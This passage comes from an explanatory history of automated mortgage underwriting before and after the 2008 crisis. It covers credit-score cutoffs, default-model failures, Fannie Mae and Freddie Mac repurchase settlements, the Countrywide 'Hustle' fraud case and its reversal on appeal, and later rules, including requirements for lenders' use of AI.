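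Fannie Mae divided its reduced-documentation loans into Alt-A and "Lender-Selected" loans, for which the lender was supposed to have chosen to ask for fewer documents. The SEC alleged that Fannie Mae left the Lender-Selected loans out of its disclosed Alt-A total, and that it had given lenders the codes for the two groups in advance. It also alleged that Lender-Selected loans went into serious delinquency at a substantially higher rate than fully documented loans with a similar risk profile. If that is right, the missing documents mattered even after the model had taken account of its other inputs. Some lenders also reduced the role of underwriters. Countrywide, for example, set up a fast-track process that took them off many loans.

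### The engines subprime lenders gave to brokers

Subprime lenders had their own automated systems, which Richard Bitner described in HousingWire. The better ones could make an exception to the lender's basic guidelines if the borrower had enough compensating factors, a decision underwriters had previously made. A broker could run an application through a lender's system and tell the customer and the estate agent that the loan was approved.

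Bitner's most specific complaint was about credit reports. When he started his company in 2000, brokers sent in applications with a credit report attached, and the lender ordered a new report when the file arrived, about three weeks later. In his example, the borrower's score had been 590, enough to borrow the full price of the house, but the new report showed 550. The borrower no longer qualified and had no money for a down payment, so the deal collapsed. Brokers hated this. Bitner says his underwriters used to turn down 10 to 15 percent of brokers' loans because of falling scores.

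Automated approval removed the second credit check. The lender's underwriter opened the system, printed the broker's credit report in the lender's name and used the original score. Most investors accepted a credit report for 60 days. Assetwise, a system run by the loan buyer GMAC Residential Funding, accepted reports for 120 days, which Bitner thought might have been the worst risk policy in the company's history. In those four months, a borrower could miss payments on every account and file for bankruptcy before the loan closed.

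By Bitner's figures, a lender that received 1,000 loans from brokers would once have stopped 100 to 150 of them at this step. These figures are his recollection of one company, and he gives no default rates for the loans that got through. Some of those borrowers would have repaid. But his example shows a weakness that had little to do with the quality of the statistics. An approval could be sound for a borrower with a score of 590 and wrong for the same borrower two months later.

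GMAC Residential Funding was also one of the first users of DU in 1995, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's list. By the 2000s it was running Assetwise under its own policy on credit reports, in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no say. Lenders had, however, learned from DU and LP to expect an instant answer that a buyer would honour.

The main thresholds came from different firms:

| Threshold | Who set it |
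|---|---|
| Which loans DU approved, and at which Expanded Approval level | Fannie Mae |
| Which loans LP accepted | Freddie Mac |
| Credit scores of 620 and 660 as lines for closer manual review | Freddie Mac in 1995, then Fannie Mae |
| Which loans a subprime system approved | The lender or investor that ran the system |
| Maximum age of a credit report in Assetwise | GMAC Residential Funding |
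| Which reduced-documentation loans counted as Alt-A at Fannie Mae | Fannie Mae |

A lender could set stricter limits than the buyer of its loans required. Loan officers and brokers did not set these limits, but they often chose which system to use and what information to enter.

### Why loans just above 620 did worse

Economists later used the 620 line to test whether lenders had become careless. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, so if lenders treat the two alike, the borrower with the higher score should be slightly less likely to default. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) found that among subprime loans with reduced documentation, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it.

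They blamed securitization, the pooling of loans into securities that investors buy. Investors were readier to buy loans with credit scores of at least 620, so a lender could expect to sell such a loan quickly. It had less reason to study the borrower, because someone else would bear the loss. The lender was more likely to have to keep a loan with a score just below 620, so it checked those borrowers more carefully.

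An invented example shows how closer checking could lead borrowers with lower scores to default less often than those with higher scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score of 619 and 1,000 have a score of 621, and 120 in each group would default if the lender accepted everyone. The lender accepts the whole 621 group, and 12 percent default. It checks the 619 group closely and turns away 200 people, including 60 who would have defaulted. Of the 800 it accepts, 60 default, or 7.5 percent.

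Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that lenders checked borrowers differently on each side of a credit score of 620 but disputed the reason. They argued that the cutoff came from lenders' underwriting rules, which followed guidance from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lenders who applied the rule to every loan would have checked borrowers below 620 more carefully, even on loans they meant to keep. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 in parts of the market where the chance of selling a loan did not change at that score. They concluded that the extra defaults above 620 come from the rule and cannot be used to measure how much securitization weakened screening.

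The history supports them on where the 620 cutoff came from. Freddie Mac recommended it in a 1995 letter to lenders, which called for "a particularly detailed review" of any borrower below it. Unless there were extenuating circumstances, underwriters were to treat a score below 620 as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay. The letter told underwriters how closely to review borrowers, and the pattern in defaults seems to reflect that difference in scrutiny.

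Investors may still have made matters worse. Buyers of subprime loans could have adopted the 620 cutoff because lenders already used it, and lenders could then have relaxed their standards further above 620 because they could sell those loans. Bubb and Kaufman's argument weakens one piece of evidence against securitization, but it doesn't show that selling loans was harmless.

Both accounts imply that careful checking kept defaults down, which seems to conflict with the underwriters' poor results in Freddie Mac's test. The two kinds of checking were probably different. Freddie Mac's reviewers reread files that another underwriter had already approved, whereas a lender dealing with a borrower who had supplied few documents could ask for more, telephone an employer or find out why a payment was late. These steps added facts that were not in any scorecard. The lender might also have demanded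 a bigger margin of safety from borrowers below the cutoff, so the lower default rate may not be entirely due to better judgement.

### When the models stopped predicting

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argued in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that default models became unreliable once lenders stopped asking about facts the data didn't record, such as how steady a borrower's job seemed.

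Suppose two applicants each have a credit score of 640 and a 10 percent down payment, but one has a permanent job and the other has a contract that ends in three months. A lender that plans to keep the loan asks about the job and refuses the second applicant. Over the years, 4 percent of its borrowers with this score and down payment default. Investors who buy the loans see the score and down payment but not the contract, so a lender that sells every loan soon stops asking about jobs and accepts both kinds of applicant. The default rate rises to 7 percent, but a model based on the earlier loans still predicts 4 percent because the borrowers' scores and down payments are the same as before.

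Rajan and his colleagues studied subprime mortgages that lenders sold into securities between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more loans to investors, the interest rates on them came to depend more on the information investors could see. A model the researchers built on data from the early years, when lenders sold fewer loans, predicted too few defaults in the later years. Its errors were largest for borrowers about whom unreported information mattered most.

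Falling house prices also pushed defaults above what models had predicted, as the double-trigger explanation would suggest. But a general fall in prices should have made the models wrong about fully documented borrowers too. The errors were concentrated among borrowers who needed closer study, which suggests that lenders' behaviour had changed as well.

Figures in testimony to the House Oversight Committee are consistent with this. In 1992, a borrower with a credit score of 620 to 659 was 7 times as likely to become seriously delinquent within two years as one with a score of 720 to 759. By about 2004 the ratio was 12, while the safer group's risk had not changed. If 0.5 percent of the safer group became delinquent, the riskier group's rate would have risen from 3.5 to 6 percent. A lender using the 1992 rate for the riskier group would have expected little more than half the actual delinquencies.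 Looser standards on other parts of the loan, such as the down payment, could also have caused the increase.

The study by Rajan and his colleagues covers subprime loans that lenders sold to private investors, so it is not a test of DU or LP. Those systems could have had the same problem to some degree, because they also worked from a fixed list of facts, shortened the list of documents a lender had to collect, and gave lenders assurance that the buyer would accept the result. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept control of their models and could update them as new defaults came in, which Freddie Mac did several times. But a loan takes a year or two to go bad, and updates could use data only from loans that already had.

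### Did automated approval help cause the boom?

Foote and colleagues' case that the looser rules did not cause the boom rests on the relationship between what people earn and what they borrow. For each year, they estimated

log(mortgage) = α + β × log(income),

where β measures how much larger the mortgages of better-paid people are. If β is 1, a household with 10 percent more income has a mortgage about 10 percent larger. If β is 0.8, the mortgage is only about 8 percent larger. Relaxing an income limit should help mostly people whose incomes are low for the house they want. They borrow more, richer households borrow as before, and β falls.

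In mortgage records from 1990 onwards, β fell through the 1990s and stopped falling when the boom began. Because lenders' income figures were unreliable, Foote and colleagues replaced them with typical incomes in the borrower's neighbourhood. They got a similar result from about 35,000 households in the American Housing Survey, a government survey independent of loan applications. After 2000, mortgages grew quickly at every level of income, which Foote and colleagues interpret as a sign that buyers and lenders everywhere expected house prices to keep rising.

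The main objection came from the economists Mian and Sufi, who had found that the number of new mortgages grew fastest in low-income areas. In reply, Foote and colleagues used credit bureau data to show that the number of mortgages people paid off or otherwise ended also grew faster in those areas. Total outstanding debt therefore rose by about the same proportion in rich and poor areas.

They think a lasting change in how lenders measured risk explains the fall in β during the 1990s better than government pressure to lend to poorer buyers does. That pressure may explain some of the early decline, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both had programmes with looser ratios by 1992. But earlier studies found that the main laws had little effect, and β stayed low after the boom, when policy had changed.

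Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied the early users of LP and DU in the years when only LP applied the new rules. They compared about 675,000 home purchase loans from 1992 to 1996, matching borrowers in the same postal area and income group whose loans went to the same kind of buyer.

They counted a loan as high if it exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's annual income, or $150,000 for a household earning $60,000. For a household with fairly heavy other debts, the old 36 percent limit applied at roughly this point. After lenders adopted LP, the share of high loans rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 22 percent, an increase they describe as about 10 percent. The average loan grew by 5 percent of income, or $3,000 for the same household. There was almost no effect on FHA and VA loans or loans sold to Fannie Mae, where LP's rules should have made little difference, so it is unlikely that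 loans grew simply because LP users were more aggressive lenders.

In a comparison of 6,426 postal areas, house prices rose by a further 1.8 percent over three years where the early LP users' market share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher. Before LP arrived, prices in areas with higher and lower shares had moved together. Areas with more early DU users saw no significant rise, which suggests that LP's rules, rather than the speed of automated approval, pushed prices up.

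These figures come from the 2026 revision, and the estimate of the effect on lending has fallen with almost every draft. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024), in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, put the increase in high loans at around 30 percent. The January 2025 draft, under the same title, gave 18 percent, and the December 2025 draft, *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, gave 17. The current estimate is 10 percent, though it depends a good deal on how the effect is measured. Part of the last drop comes from how the percentage is calculated. The January 2025 draft used a base of 15 percent of loans, so its 18 percent increase meant about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 in 2026. The price estimate has been steadier, at 1.5 percent for a slightly smaller difference in market share in January 2025 and 1.8 percent since.

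The claim about the whole country has changed more. In January 2025, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated that the systems raised national prices by about 24 percent between 1993 and 2002, more than half of the total rise. In the 2026 version, they estimate 16 percent between 1993 and 2005 and claim only that the systems could have had an important effect. Both calculations depend heavily on extending the result for a few early users to everyone who came later. If 4.4 points of market share raised prices by 1.8 percent, simple scaling implies that 60 points, about the share that DU and LP eventually reached, would raise them by about 25 percent. The 2026 figure is lower partly because it allows for places where builders can easily build more houses.

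Scaling up also assumes that there was enough money to lend. Lenders in one town can draw funds from the rest of the country when they relax their rules, but if all lenders do so at once, interest rates may rise and hold prices back. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan acknowledge this but point out that money for mortgages was plentiful during the boom. Their estimate of how strongly prices respond to borrowing is also somewhat higher than others have found, which is another reason to treat the 16 percent as an upper estimate.

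Johnson and Tzur-Ilan disagree with Foote and colleagues on two points. Most lenders adopted the systems from 1998, closer to the start of the national boom, but Foote and colleagues assumed they took effect as soon as they came out in 1995. Foote and colleagues also looked for extra price growth in low-income areas and did not find it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that LP increased borrowing at all income levels, so there was no reason to expect prices to rise faster in poor areas.

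The first point is strong, but the second is less certain because the estimates for separate income groups are imprecise. The effect was 1.3 percentage points smaller for the poorest quarter of borrowers than for the richest, with a standard error of 2.3. The data are compatible with a much larger effect on poorer borrowers, or with none. An equal effect on all borrowers also doesn't explain why β fell during the 1990s.

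Neither study measures how Expanded Approval or the subprime systems affected house prices. The loans in Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's data end in 1996, before either was in wide use. Their result is best read as evidence that DU and LP helped prices rise in the late 1990s by enabling ordinary borrowers to take larger loans. For the peak years of subprime lending, the case against automated approval rests on the default rates, the evidence on the 620 credit score cutoff and accounts like Bitner's.

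Common rules may also have spread the effects more widely. When Freddie Mac changes LP, the change simultaneously affects the customers of every lender that uses it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that house prices moved more closely together in pairs of counties where different lenders had adopted LP early. The effect was small, about one percentage point of correlation for a typical difference between pairs, but it appeared only after LP was released.

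Both explanations of the boom could be partly right. In the December 2025 draft, the price effect more than doubled after 1996, to 3.9 percent by 2000. That was more than the extra borrowing could explain, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggested that buyers who had seen prices rise bid more because they expected prices to keep rising. In the 2026 revision, they call this long-run evidence suggestive. If it is right, looser rules in DU and LP helped start the rise in prices that buyers and lenders later took for granted, including the subprime lenders whose loans neither system had approved.

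## Who was held to account when the loans failed?

In September 2008, the federal government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because of their mounting mortgage losses. By autumn 2011, the Treasury had put more than $162 billion into them, so taxpayers paid for many of the loans that failed. The companies then tried to recover part of the money from the lenders that had sold them the loans.

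### Sending the loans back

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac seldom examined a mortgage before buying it. They usually looked for defects after the borrower had stopped paying. *Evaluation of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Oversight of Freddie Mac's Repurchase* (2011), by the Office of Inspector General at FHFA, the companies' regulator, gives two examples of such defects: a house worth much less than the paperwork claimed, or a borrower who did not have the income on the application. Either one broke the lender's promises and entitled the company that had bought the loan to demand that the lender buy it back.

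A lender could appeal against a demand, and most did, but a failed appeal did not extend the deadline. The lender bought back the mortgage if it still existed, or reimbursed the loss if the house had already gone through foreclosure. The companies could also accept less, for instance by sharing the loss.

Lenders were slow to pay repurchase demands. Between 2009 and 2012, unresolved demands reached $19.6 billion at Fannie Mae and $3.9 billion at Freddie Mac, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Oversight of Enterprise Handling of Aged Repurchase Demands* (2014). At the end of 2012, more than 65 percent of Fannie Mae's demands had been unresolved for over 120 days. These totals overstate what the lenders stood to lose because they count the full balance of each loan, and a lender could still recover part of the money from the house.

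Delay cost lenders little. Freddie Mac had the right to charge a late fee at an annual rate three percentage points above the prime rate, then 3.25 percent, or about $1,040 a month on a $200,000 loan. But it charged no one until October 2010, and the Inspector General estimated that it had passed up as much as $284 million by the end of 2012. Fannie Mae had no late fee in its contracts and told the regulator that setting one up could cost $5.4 million.

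The largest sums came from bulk settlements. Bank of America had bought Countrywide in 2008, and in the last days of 2010 the regulator approved its agreements to pay Freddie Mac $1.35 billion and Fannie Mae $1.52 billion. The Freddie Mac agreement ended most past, present and future claims on 787,000 loans that Countrywide had sold to Freddie Mac, for about $1,700 a loan. That would cover an $80,000 loss on one loan in 47.

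Members of Congress questioned whether the settlement was enough. A senior examiner at the regulator had warned in mid-2010 that Freddie Mac's way of reviewing loans could lead to "billions of dollars of losses". Freddie Mac mainly reviewed loans that had run into trouble within two years, but many loans from the boom failed later. The examiner's managers approved the settlement without testing this concern. They suspended further similar settlements only after the Inspector General started asking questions, and Freddie Mac then widened its reviews. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA-OIG* (2012) reported that Freddie Mac now expected to make between $2.2 billion and $3.4 billion in repurchase requests overall.

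Fannie Mae's 2010 agreement with Bank of America had left future claims open, and in January 2013 the bank settled again for nearly $12 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OIG Flags Review Shortfalls in Fannie/BofA Deal* (2013). The regulator also told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to finish reviewing their pre-crisis loans by the end of that year, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie, Freddie Complete Pre-Financial Crisis Repurchase Reviews, End 2013 With Settlements* (2014) lists several more settlements. The firm that owned the lender by then made these payments, so Bank of America's shareholders paid for loans that Countrywide's staff had approved before the bank owned Countrywide.

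### False facts or poor judgement?

The published totals do not separate repurchases caused by false data from those caused by an underwriter's poor judgement. However, Fannie Mae's contracts included a waiver for loans that DU had approved, so poor judgement could be a ground for repurchase mainly on loans that people had approved by hand, or where the lender had already lost the waiver because of a data error.

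Freddie Mac asked lenders to buy back 59,513 of the 250,833 loans it reviewed between 2005 and July 2010, or 24 percent, according to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Reports on Progress since Review of Bank of America Repurchase Settlement*. By September 2010, lenders had reimbursed it for 35,569 of them. On the other three-quarters of the loans it reviewed, Freddie Mac either found no broken promise by the lender or did not pursue one. Some of those borrowers had presumably defaulted because they lost a job or fell ill.

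Defects were also rarer among loans that took longer to fail. In HousingWire, a critic of the Inspector General quoted Freddie Mac's analysis of loans made from 2004 to 2006. Among borrowers who paid on time for 36 months and then defaulted, 3.7 percent had a loan that Freddie Mac could have sent back. After 48 months of on-time payments, the share was 1.7 percent. These figures give some support to Freddie Mac's old practice of concentrating on early failures. Borrowers whose income was overstated are likely to fall behind early, because they cannot afford the payments from the start.

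### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

The government's most direct attempt to punish a lender for how it handled automated approvals was its case over Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane, or "Hustle". Countrywide ran this process from August 2007 to May 2008 in Full Spectrum Lending, a division that had made subprime loans until that market collapsed and was switching to loans it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The fullest account is *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), the government's argument to the appeal court. The brief cites the trial record throughout, but government lawyers wrote it and chose the evidence that helped their case.

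The process kept CLUES, Countrywide's own automated underwriting system, and removed the person who checked what went into it. This is how a loan that CLUES accepted moved through the division:

| Step | Before | In the Swim Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's data | Clerk | Loan specialist |
| Assess the risk | CLUES | CLUES |
| Check the data | Underwriter | The same loan specialist |
| Clear the conditions | Underwriter | The same loan specialist |
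| Clear the loan to close | Underwriter | The same loan specialist |

CLUES's builders wrote in 1995 that once the system approved a loan, Countrywide funded it without further review. Either the company later added an underwriter's check, or the builders did not count that check as a review. By 2007, an underwriter checked loans after approval and before funding, and the Swim Lane removed that step.

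Countrywide gave its loan specialists, who were clerks, underwriting authority without the basic training required of underwriters, and later relaxed the requirements because too few could pass. The process soon included loans on which borrowers simply stated their income. The specialist had to decide whether that income was reasonable for someone in the borrower's job, which CLUES could not do and which normally took an experienced underwriter. The process also included Expanded Approval loans, the riskier class that Fannie Mae had added to DU.

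Countrywide cut the pay of loan processors whose work scored badly on a measure called Quality of Grade, until Rebecca Mairone, chief operating officer of a Countrywide division, suspended the penalty. From August 2007, the division paid bonuses for closing loans quickly and in volume, with a target of thirty loans a month for each specialist. Later it lowered base pay, so that employees depended more on the bonuses, and ran contests with names like "On Fire February".

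Staff objected from the start. Edward O'Donnell, who worked under Mairone, forwarded colleagues' fears that the company no longer cared about quality and would fund everything, then worry about it later. She replied, "sounds like it may work". In a pilot, the division's own reviewers rated 41 percent of the loans "high risk", meaning errors could make them unfit for sale. By the autumn of 2007 the figure was well over 80 percent, and staff were correcting only about 5 percent of the errors before the loans closed. At the end of November, Mairone ordered that the quality reports go only to her, that reviewers stop telling specialists about their mistakes, and that specialists stop using a checklist that had been mandatory.

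Another department audited loans after they closed. In the first quarter of 2008, it found about 30 percent of the division's loans "severely unsatisfactory", compared with an industry norm of about 4 percent. The division's president wanted more effort put into challenging the findings, and staff received incentives for getting them overturned.

### The verdict

O'Donnell filed a suit on the government's behalf in February 2012, and the government brought its own complaint that October. The government relied on a 1989 law, FIRREA, which allows civil penalties for fraud that affects a federally insured bank. It made the unusual argument that the affected bank was the defendant itself, because Countrywide had put itself at risk.

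An expert underwriter working for the government reviewed a random sample of the 28,882 Swim Lane loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. About 43 percent of the sample were materially defective, which implies about 12,400 defective loans in total. Bharara and colleagues wrote of "tens of thousands" of defective loans, which their own figures do not support. The percentage measures whether the loans met the required standard and does not directly measure how many borrowers defaulted.

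On 23 October 2013, after a month-long trial, the jury found Countrywide, Bank of America as its successor, and Mairone liable for fraud. In July 2014, Judge Jed Rakoff ordered the bank to pay $1.27 billion and Mairone $1 million. He based the bank's penalty on the amount that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had paid in connection with the fraud, without deducting what they got back. The Los Angeles Times' *BofA ordered to pay $1.3 billion over Countrywide lending program* (2014) reported that Mairone's lawyer called her a scapegoat and said he would appeal.

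The defendants asked Rakoff to throw out the verdict, and he answered their arguments in *Memorandum Order* (Rakoff, 2015). They said the reviewers' "high risk" ratings concerned procedure, not loan quality, but he pointed out that Mairone herself had admitted that parts of the review, such as the findings on appraisals, did bear on quality. When they argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could always send bad loans back, he replied that promising a refund does not make a false statement about the goods unimportant. Mairone said that "investment quality", the standard in the contracts, was different from quality in the ordinary sense, so warnings about one had not alerted her to the other. Rakoff thought this defied common sense.

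A CLUES approval did not help the defence either. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought these loans only if Countrywide represented that they were of investment quality, and Rakoff found that neither buyer had ever waived this requirement. Countrywide's own manual defined an investment-quality loan as one to a borrower who could be expected to pay on time, secured by an adequate property and made according to the company's rules.

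The defence had a better argument about causes, that Countrywide's other loans from the same period were just as bad, but Rakoff kept out its evidence for this. If the claim was true, the Swim Lane may have mattered less than the general state of lending at the company. The government said that the division's rate of severe defects was more than twice that of other Countrywide divisions, and an internal review blamed the changes Mairone had made. The evidence that removing underwriters did harm is strong, but no one ran the two processes side by side on similar borrowers.

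### The appeal

On 23 May 2016, a federal appeals court in New York reversed both penalties, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2016) reported. The court held that the government had proved a breach of contract but not fraud, and it did not find that the loans were good.

Whether a broken promise was also a lie depends on what the lender intended when it made the promise. Suppose a lender signs a contract in January to deliver sound loans and means to do so, but in August starts sending loans it knows are bad and says nothing. It has broken its promise, and the buyer can demand repurchase, but the promise was honest when the lender made it. It would have been a lie if the lender had already planned in January to send bad loans. The court found no evidence that Countrywide intended to break its promise when it made it, or that it later made any false statement about the loans.

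The government disagreed, arguing in its brief that Countrywide represented each loan as investment quality when it delivered it, so every sale of a known bad loan was a new lie. Rakoff had also treated the representations as statements of present fact. The case therefore depended on whether Countrywide had made a single promise at the start of the contract or a new statement with every loan.

In *The Second Circuit Polices the Contract-Tort Boundary* (2016), Klass wrote that the ruling followed the usual law, but that this law is bad. In his view, a seller that breaks a contract should have to say so, especially when the buyer is unlikely to find out soon. This fits mortgages well, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac checked few loans until borrowers defaulted. Klass was a committed critic, having argued since 2007 that buyers should be able to sue over a seller's false statements about how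 it is carrying out a contract. He thought it clear that Countrywide had knowingly delivered bad mortgages, and he thought Rakoff had been right to take a more flexible view of fraud.

Klass also thought the case might have gone differently under the False Claims Act, which treats a request for government money as an implied statement that the seller has kept its contract. Rakoff had dismissed the claims under that act early on. Klass understood that the act did not cover Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until 2009, a year after the Swim Lane closed.

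In the end, the bank paid nothing for fraud in this case, but it had paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac nearly $15 billion in the settlements described above, which covered far more loans. Under the contract, the firm was liable without proof of what its managers intended. Mairone, the only individual defendant, owed nothing after the appeal.

### The executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In 2011 the SEC sued six former executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, alleging that the companies had left subprime and reduced-documentation loans out of their reports to investors. It did not accuse the executives of carelessly setting the rules for the companies' automated underwriting systems, Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Loan Prospector (LP).

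None of the suits ended in a finding of liability. Freddie Mac's three executives settled in 2015. Richard Syron, its former chief executive, agreed to a payment of $250,000, and the other two agreed to $50,000 and $10,000. They also accepted temporary limits on their role in financial reporting. Two of the Fannie Mae executives settled later that year for smaller sums. Daniel Mudd, Fannie Mae's former chief executive, settled in August 2016 without admitting wrongdoing, and Fannie Mae agreed to pay the Treasury $100,000 on his behalf. The government already controlled Fannie Mae and was taking nearly all of its profits, so the payment effectively moved money within the government.

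The SEC's case was probably hard to win because it depended on the meaning of "subprime", which had no agreed definition. The case would have been much the same if people had underwritten every loan by hand.

### Underwriters who said no

Underwriters who objected to loans had little protection. Audrey Streater, a former IndyMac underwriter, was one of several who told the Center for Responsible Lending that managers had overridden them. Another, Scott Montilla, said managers reversed about half of his refusals. These are allegations by former employees, collected by a campaigning group, and no court tested them. IndyMac failed in July 2008.

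The Countrywide accounts are somewhat better evidence because they come from trial witnesses, whom the defence could question. Mairone had earlier run a group called New Customer Acquisition, which also set quotas and let loan processors clear their own loans. According to Bharara and colleagues, some processors there could not go home until they had approved a loan, and employees complained that the pressure drove some of them to clear conditions fraudulently. When the Swim Lane started, the division brought over many of the same processors and managers. Staff also said that managers pressed them to sign off on underwriting authority for specialists they had never met.

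Eileen Foster, who led Countrywide's fraud investigations, lost her job after Bank of America took over the lender. In 2011, the Department of Labor found that the company had dismissed her in retaliation for reporting fraud, and ordered it to reinstate her and pay about $930,000. The bank disputed the finding. Her case shows how staff who raised alarms were treated, but has little bearing on automated underwriting because it concerned people who forged documents and hid reports of fraud.

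### What loan officers faced

The High Speed Swim Lane suit named no loan officers or loan specialists, although specialists had cleared all the loans. The government pursued the people who had designed the process and the pay. This was reasonable, since a specialist on reduced base pay with a target of thirty loans a month had little room to be careful. But it also meant that no individual had to answer for any particular loan.

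Loan officers and brokers who committed fraud could go to prison. In June 2008, the Justice Department announced that Operation Malicious Mortgage had led to charges against 406 people in less than four months, including some who worked in the mortgage business. Prosecutors had to prove that a person knew a figure was false, which excluded officers who only had doubts.

The other consequences were commercial. Many loan officers lost their jobs when their employers closed or stopped lending, whether or not their own loans had gone bad. An officer normally kept the commission on a mortgage that later failed, since the commission depended only on the loan closing. Employers could have tied pay to how loans turned out. Countrywide's Quality of Grade penalty partly did this, but Mairone suspended it.

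### Names and pay

The SAFE Act of 2008 dealt with loan officers individually. Those who work for mortgage companies must now pass a test, take at least 20 hours of classes, undergo a background check and hold a state licence. A state must refuse anyone who has ever been convicted of a felony involving fraud or dishonesty. Loan officers at banks only have to register. Both groups receive a permanent number that they keep when they change employers.

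Since 2014, lenders have had to print the loan officer's name and ID number on the loan documents. A buyer or regulator can now sort bad loans by the person who took the applications. This exposes patterns that brokers could once leave behind by changing firms, though it does not make an officer liable for an honest approval.

Federal rules stopped lenders from paying loan officers more for putting a customer into a loan with a higher interest rate, which ended the yield spread payments brokers had received for such loans. Lenders may still pay officers a percentage of the amount borrowed, so an officer paid this way earns less by persuading a customer to take a smaller loan.

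### A duty to the borrower

Before the crisis, lenders made their promises about a loan to its buyer or insurer. Since January 2014, most mortgage lenders have also had a duty to the borrower. Under the ability-to-repay rule, they must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can afford the loan, based on income, debts and other facts they have checked against reliable records. A borrower can sue over a breach and can raise it as a defence against foreclosure, even if the lender has sold the loan.

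A "qualified mortgage" gave the lender strong protection from such claims. The usual limit was a debt-to-income ratio of 43 percent, but the rule made a temporary exception for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy. The official commentary allowed a lender to show that a loan met this exception with an approval from DU or LP, as long as the data were accurate and the lender had met the conditions. A loan with a ratio of 48 percent could still qualify if DU approved it. For several years, an automated approval helped a lender prove that it had obeyed the law on judging affordability. From October 2022, a test based mainly on the loan's price replaced both the 43 percent limit and the exception.

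The rule made it illegal to lend on a stated income that nobody had checked. Under the Swim Lane, checking income had been the clerks' job. The rule did not bring back the old compensating-factor argument or require an underwriter to judge each household.

### Shorter liability, earlier checks

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also changed what they asked of lenders. In 2010, Fannie Mae began a programme to catch bad loans before it bought them. According to National Mortgage News, lenders had to pull a second credit report, among other things. Richard Bitner had complained that this check had disappeared from subprime lending.

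The larger change came in 2013. Until then, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could demand that lenders buy back most defaulted loans at any point in the life of the loan (FHFA Office of Inspector General, 2014). For loans the companies bought from 1 January 2013, lenders were released from certain promises once the borrower had paid acceptably for a set period, in most cases 36 months. These promises covered the underwriting of the borrower and the condition and value of the house. Other promises lasted for the life of the loan, including that it involved no misstatements, misrepresentations or omissions, and that the lender had obeyed the law.

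Suppose two loans approved by hand both default after four years of good payments. The underwriter had weak reasons for accepting a debt ratio of 42 percent on the first, and the income on the second was false. Under the old contracts, the lender might have had to buy back both. Under the new ones, it is liable only for the second, because three years of payments gave a hand-approved loan something close to the protection that a DU approval gave on the first day.

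The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Representation and Warranty Framework* (2014) criticised how the regulator had done this. The companies now had to find defects early, because their right to complain about some of them would expire. Yet they had bought 5.6 million loans worth more than $1.13 trillion in 2013 before finishing the software to check them. The report also objected that the regulator had chosen 36 months without testing the companies' analysis, when Freddie Mac's figures showed that 48 months would leave fewer defective loans unchallenged. The HousingWire critic thought the danger overstated. The gap between 3.7 and 1.7 percent of later defaults is small, but the figures date from when lenders expected to answer for a loan throughout its life. Lenders who know their liability will expire might become less careful.

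Fannie Mae went further in October 2016 with a programme called Day 1 Certainty. If an approved electronic service confirms the borrower's income, savings or job, Fannie Mae gives up the right to demand repurchase over the confirmed item, without a three-year wait. Freddie Mac introduced similar relief. Since the 1990s, the system's owner had been responsible for the judgement and the lender for the facts. Under the programme, Fannie Mae is also responsible for some of the facts on loans with confirmed data.

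### Lenders that use AI

Some lenders now use AI to read pay stubs and bank statements or to question applicants, work that loan officers and processors used to do. In December 2025, Freddie Mac added requirements for lenders' use of AI to its guide, effective in March 2026. Lenders that use AI must have policies for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, and must monitor their systems. They are responsible whether they built the tool or bought it. These requirements resemble what the OCC told national banks about scoring models in 1997, but they also apply to independent mortgage companies, which the OCC's bulletin did not cover.

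Under Fannie Mae's waiver, the lender is answerable in a different way, because the data must be accurate no matter who or what entered them. Suppose an AI tool reads a monthly income of $4,500 as $5,400. With debt payments of $2,400, DU would calculate a ratio of 44 percent instead of 53. If DU approves the loan, the lender loses its waiver just as it would if a clerk had mistyped the number, even though no employee saw the wrong figure. If the lender had used one of the approved services instead, DU could have checked the income against the employer's records and left it unconfirmed.
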